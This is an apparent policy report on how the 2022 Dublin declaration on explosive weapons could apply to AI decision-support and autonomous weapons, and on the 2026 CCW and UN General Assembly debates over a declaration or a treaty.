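An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. Minor pointed out that such tools fall outside the category of autonomous weapons, though reports already link them to serious civilian harm. The Dublin declaration does cover their use. Paragraph 3.3 depends on the weapon and the harm that forces may expect, and paragraph 3.4 on the effects they can reasonably foresee, so both apply whether an analyst or a computer proposed the target.

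If software found the mortar team beside the pumping station by comparing drone video with radar data, and put it at the top of a list of 40 targets, the commander would still have to follow his country's policy on firing unguided artillery into a town, and his planners would still have to consider the water supply. The software may estimate blast damage well but contain no information about water pipes, in which case someone has to supply it. A low casualty estimate does not satisfy paragraph 3.4 if a glance at a map would have shown the pumping station.

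Each of the 40 strikes on the list might do modest damage, but together they could cut off power to half the town. Because paragraph 3.4 of the declaration covers planning as well as individual attacks, planners should add up the damage across the whole list. This is more important, and harder to do, when software proposes targets faster than people can study them.

An autonomous weapon with an explosive warhead also comes under these paragraphs when a force uses it in a populated area. The declaration does not cover a machine gun that selects its own targets, or an attack on a lone vehicle in the desert. It also does not specify how closely a person must check a computer's recommendation before acting on it. Endorsing states could add a rule on this to their national policies under 3.1 and 3.3 without negotiating anything new.

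### A drafting exercise

The following clauses are hypothetical. They carry four paragraphs of the Dublin declaration over to autonomous weapons with as few changes of substance as possible:

- Use (from 3.3): Our armed forces will restrict, or where appropriate refrain from, the use of autonomous weapon systems in populated areas where they may expect to harm civilians.
- Foreseeable effects (from 3.4): When they plan and carry out attacks with these systems, our forces will consider the direct and indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, including harm from mistaken targets. They will assess the results where feasible and learn from them.
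- Data (from 4.2): Where feasible and appropriate, we will collect and publish data on civilian harm from attacks in which an autonomous weapon system selected the target.
- Review (from 4.7): We will meet regularly to review our progress and consider further measures. The UN, the ICRC and NGOs may attend.

Many armed forces could accept the clause limiting the use of autonomous weapons in towns without giving up much that they do now. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that forces already use these weapons against military objectives such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and often under human supervision. This gives the clause an advantage over the Dublin declaration, whose supporters were trying to change how armies use their standard artillery. But the ICRC also finds that the limits on where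 forces use autonomous weapons, and against which targets, are loosening, so the advantage may not last.

The clause also has a weakness, because it applies only when forces may expect to harm civilians. A gunner knows where he is aiming and roughly how far his shells may stray, so he can judge whether to expect harm. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when. The less he knows, the more easily he can say he expected no harm. A better draft would restrict the weapon's use wherever civilians are likely to be present, unless the force has good evidence that the weapon can tell them from its targets. This would be close to the presumption the ICRC wanted for explosive weapons with wide-area effects.

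### What outsiders can see

NGOs can compile statistics on much of the damage from an explosion without the attacker's cooperation, because journalists photograph craters and collapsed walls and hospitals record the injured.

Physical evidence from a strike usually doesn't show how autonomous the weapon was. The rubble of a house would look the same whether a pilot steered the drone there or its software chose the house. Investigators who recover parts of the drone may learn what it was able to do, but probably not which mode it was in. The armed force keeps the logs that record this. The public knows of the alleged overreliance on AI in the Minab strike only through the press.

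The data clause would therefore depend almost entirely on official records. NGOs could still count the dead, but they could not tell which deaths were caused by autonomous attacks. One remedy would be for states to promise to keep logs of every autonomous attack and open them to an independent investigator when civilians die. The US-led declaration's measure on auditing is a modest start, but it provides only for audits by the state's own defence personnel.

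Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than explosive weapons. States agreed to the Dublin declaration without defining an explosive weapon in it, but the term clearly covers a howitzer shell. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) found that states still disagreed on how to define autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. The endorsers of the US-led declaration describe autonomy as a spectrum. A government could then avoid all four draft clauses by saying that an operator watched the screen and could have stopped the attack. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations raised this difficulty when they asked whether "pressing a button" amounts to meaningful human involvement.

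### Development and testing

The Dublin declaration deals with weapons that armies have used for generations. Commanders can look up their blast and accuracy, so states did not need a clause on how to design or test the weapons.

Much of the danger from an autonomous weapon arises before anyone deploys it. Whether it can tell an ambulance from an army truck depends on the images its developers trained it on and the conditions in which they tested it. A commander cannot discover this on the day of an attack. To say what harm he can "reasonably foresee", he needs test results from places like the one he is fighting in, and a software update may make the old results useless. Afina similarly concluded from UNIDIR's tabletop exercises, in which participants worked through fictional military scenarios, that decisions on design, procurement and testing often determine the outcome long before deployment.

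The US-led declaration is stronger than the Dublin declaration on testing. It includes measures on testing systems throughout their life and on checking that those that continue to learn have not lost critical safety features. A useful text on autonomous weapons would need these measures as well as Dublin's provisions on foreseeable harm, data and restrictions on use.

Review meetings would also need to change. A conference every year or two, as in the Dublin process, is reasonable for revising artillery regulations, but a drone's software may go through many versions between meetings. Officers can also discuss how buildings channel a blast without revealing much, while disclosing the error rate of a target-recognition system would show an enemy how to fool it. Some participants from West Asia and the Middle East raised this tension between transparency and security with UNIDIR. Small technical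 meetings between armed forces might make more progress than a public conference, but they would leave out the NGOs that have done most of the scrutiny in the Dublin process.

Private companies would have to be involved too. They make many of the design choices in military AI and often maintain the systems after delivery. Many states will buy systems that they could not build or fully test themselves. The four draft clauses commit only governments and their forces. A government could close part of this gap by buying only from companies that agree by contract to hand over the test results and logs.

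## A declaration or a treaty for autonomous weapons

The four draft clauses would not satisfy most of the governments in the main international talks on autonomous weapons, because about 100 states want a treaty. They have sought it mainly in the CCW, the forum that supporters of the Dublin declaration left because any party can block a decision there.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW's protocols include a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which other states and NGOs can also attend. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies to every weapon system and that people remain responsible for decisions to use one, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The group did not agree on whether a treaty, a political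 declaration or guidance on existing law should follow.

Many states have since come to favour a two-tiered approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that no force could use lawfully and set limits on the rest. In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to finish by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected points of provisional agreement in a "rolling text" that delegates went through repeatedly. The text covers definitions, prohibitions, limits, accountability, and precautions before, during and after an attack.

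In September 2025, 42 states called this text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

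### The Review Conference of November 2026

In November 2019, the month it opened its consultations on explosive weapons, Ireland was among the few states that favoured a political declaration on autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty, and on 22 October 2026 it led a group of 50 states that asked the CCW's Review Conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, names France and Germany among the 50. Both had argued in the Dublin process that existing law was enough for explosive weapons. The United Kingdom, which had co-signed that argument, did not join the group.

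The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules.

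The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The parties settled on this wording because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) noted that the agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

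The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is some progress on paper, because the new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than only elements of one. But any party can still block the instrument, and the parties could meet their 2028 deadline by adopting a political declaration.

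### Votes in the General Assembly

States that want a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In 2023, Austria, which later organised workshops on the Dublin declaration, led the effort to pass the first resolution on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a second resolution, three voted against and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch 2024).

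The next vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025, was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

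These majorities are much larger than the group of about 100 states that supports binding rules. A government can vote for more talks without wanting a treaty, and the resolutions do not bind anyone. But the votes show that the Assembly could start its own negotiations if enough states lost patience with the CCW.

### The case for a declaration

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac 2025), a study for the research institute SIPRI, gives the fullest account of what officials think about the choice between a declaration and a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with NGOs and with government representatives from every UN regional group. They seldom report how many people held a view, so "some interviewees" could mean a few people or many. The precedents they discuss are mostly treaties, and the comparisons with the Dublin process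 below are this report's own.

Interviewees generally agreed that political declarations have little legal effect but can shape expectations, influence what states do and help later law develop. Some argued that "something is better than nothing", because even a modest text gives states something to build on and may restrain armed forces in the meantime. This matters more the longer a treaty takes, and some interviewees expected to wait another decade for one.

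States could base a declaration on the 2019 principles, the REAIM and US-led texts, or wording already agreed in the CCW. The September 2026 text, which came after the interviews, has made this easier.

Many interviewees also stressed that an agreement would do little without the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, such as China, India, Russia and the United States. Some of these states might accept a declaration but refuse a treaty. The United States, for example, endorsed the Dublin declaration while insisting that it created no legal principle.

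Blanchard later argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the public debate has shrunk to "ban or bust". Officials privately weigh a wider range of options, including guidance on how existing law applies, which the United Kingdom proposed in 2022. Others suggested a standing panel to follow the technology and how states test it. Such a panel could be useful whatever form the main agreement takes.

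The Dublin declaration offers modest support for the case for a declaration on autonomous weapons. Switzerland and New Zealand changed their rules without a treaty requiring it, though most endorsing states had changed little by 2025.

### The case against

Several of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees warned that governments sometimes treat a declaration as the end of the process. Drafters keep the wording vague to hold on to supporters, so the text states an intention without settling the details. A related fear was that unambitious states would cite any agreement, however weak, as proof that they had done their part. One interviewee would reject even a ban if it covered only weapons that do not exist.

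Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it helped to found, want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. Human Rights Watch says a handful of military powers have exploited the consensus rule to block it. When the November talks ended, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying binding law "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

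The ICRC also wants a legally binding instrument, which its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require human supervision.

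The "business as usual" response of some states to the Dublin declaration supports the worry about endpoints. So does the Seoul Blueprint. Blanchard and Goussac note that states committed themselves in it only to further discussion of measures for responsible military AI.

But a declaration can also be the first step towards a treaty if its drafters write it that way. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo declared that they would conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. They and others adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and opened it for signature that December. Like the Dublin declaration of 2022, the Oslo declaration was not binding, but it set a deadline for a treaty. In the 2022 declaration, states promised only to meet regularly and identify "any relevant additional measures". Governments that want both a declaration and a treaty on autonomous weapons could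 use the declaration to pledge that they will conclude the treaty by a set date.

### What made earlier treaty processes work

In their 2022 report on alternative routes to a treaty, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic identified four features of successful processes. The table applies them to the Dublin process and the CCW talks.

| Feature | Dublin process | CCW talks on autonomous weapons |
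|---|---|---|
| Common purpose | Partial: states wanted to reduce civilian harm but disagreed on whether that required new limits | Weak: about 100 states want binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel oppose them |
| Voting | None, but Ireland controlled the draft and no state had a veto | None in practice: decisions need consensus |
| Deadlines | Loose: 31 months from the first consultation to the agreed text, partly because of the pandemic | An end date of 2026 for the elements, now 2028 for the instrument |
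| Inclusivity | Strong: open to all states, with the UN, the ICRC and NGOs taking part | Fairly strong: other states and NGOs can attend, but only parties decide |

The Dublin process clearly had one of the four features, inclusivity. Its most important advantage over the CCW was a substitute for voting that gave no state a veto. Ireland could reject France's proposal to restate the proportionality rule, and France could decide only whether to endorse the result. In the CCW, France could have blocked the paragraph. Ireland still made concessions to win endorsements, including the words "as appropriate", so a process without a veto does not guarantee a strong text.

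Dropping the demand for binding law would not have solved the problem in Geneva, because Russia objected to negotiating at all and could block a declaration in the CCW as easily as a protocol. A declaration becomes much easier to agree on only when its supporters take it to another forum, where they could also negotiate a treaty.

Changing forum also has drawbacks. Most of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought that a process outside the UN would have less legitimacy and might fail to attract the states that matter. Several were uneasy about following the example of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Some said its supporters had left the usual forums too quickly and drafted it in haste. Many preferred to exhaust the UN's options first. By November 2026 some observers and former military officials were telling Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process.

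The General Assembly might be a compromise, since it is part of the UN and can decide by majority. But Russia and the United States could still vote against a treaty there and stay out of it.

### Why campaigners accepted a declaration in Dublin

Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the ICRC all supported a political declaration on explosive weapons, and all three want a treaty on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent because the groups asked for different things in each case.

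The campaign on explosive weapons sought to limit rather than ban equipment that almost every army has. Governments can write such limits into their own targeting rules and training without a treaty, so a declaration is a reasonable way to start.

Many states want prohibitions as well as limits on autonomous weapons. A prohibition loses much of its value if each government can decide when following it is "appropriate". If a declaration discouraged weapons that target people by their heat signature, and one army then used them in a war, its enemy would have a strong reason to do the same and no legal duty under the declaration to refrain. A treaty would not remove the temptation, but it would make using the weapons unlawful for its parties and give their courts and prosecutors a rule to apply.

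The two cases also differ in timing. Artillery was long established by the time of the Dublin talks, whereas activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet in widespread use. Armed forces would give up less by accepting a ban now than after they had bought many of these drones and built their training around them.

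Some of SIPRI's interviewees feared that, with the technology at an early stage, states would regulate too soon and miss its most common uses. Others thought that states would agree only after a clear, high-profile disaster. They cited Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, which gave momentum to the 2008 treaty banning them. They may be right about how diplomacy works, but waiting for a disaster would do nothing to prevent it. A treaty could reduce the risk of early mistakes by setting general prohibitions first and leaving technical limits to annexes that its parties can update.

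### When states leave a treaty

Opponents of a treaty can reply that binding law does not guarantee restraint. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the Anti-Personnel Mines Convention, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. After the convention's six-month waiting period, the five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

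All five countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and all cited security when they announced they would leave the landmine treaty. Some of SIPRI's interviewees saw the same reasoning in the talks on autonomous weapons, where states do not want to accept limits that their adversaries reject. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same pressure as soon as it entered into force.

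The withdrawals also show that a treaty can set conditions on leaving. A state that leaves the landmine convention has to notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. In June 2025 Ukraine announced that it would stop applying the convention and called this a suspension, although the convention has no procedure for one.

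A government can abandon a political declaration without telling anyone. The United States cut back its civilian-protection programme without leaving the Dublin declaration, so other endorsing states received no formal notice they could object to. By contrast, the parliaments of the five countries that left the landmine treaty debated and voted on the decision.

Treaties can have lasting physical effects too. Finland destroyed about a million landmines after it joined the convention, so it no longer had that stockpile when it left. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have less of this effect. If the banned function were software in a drone that the treaty otherwise allowed, a state could restore it within days of leaving, or secretly before then. Negotiators could respond with a longer notice period for withdrawal and with rules on testing and record-keeping that would make it harder to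 restore the function secretly.
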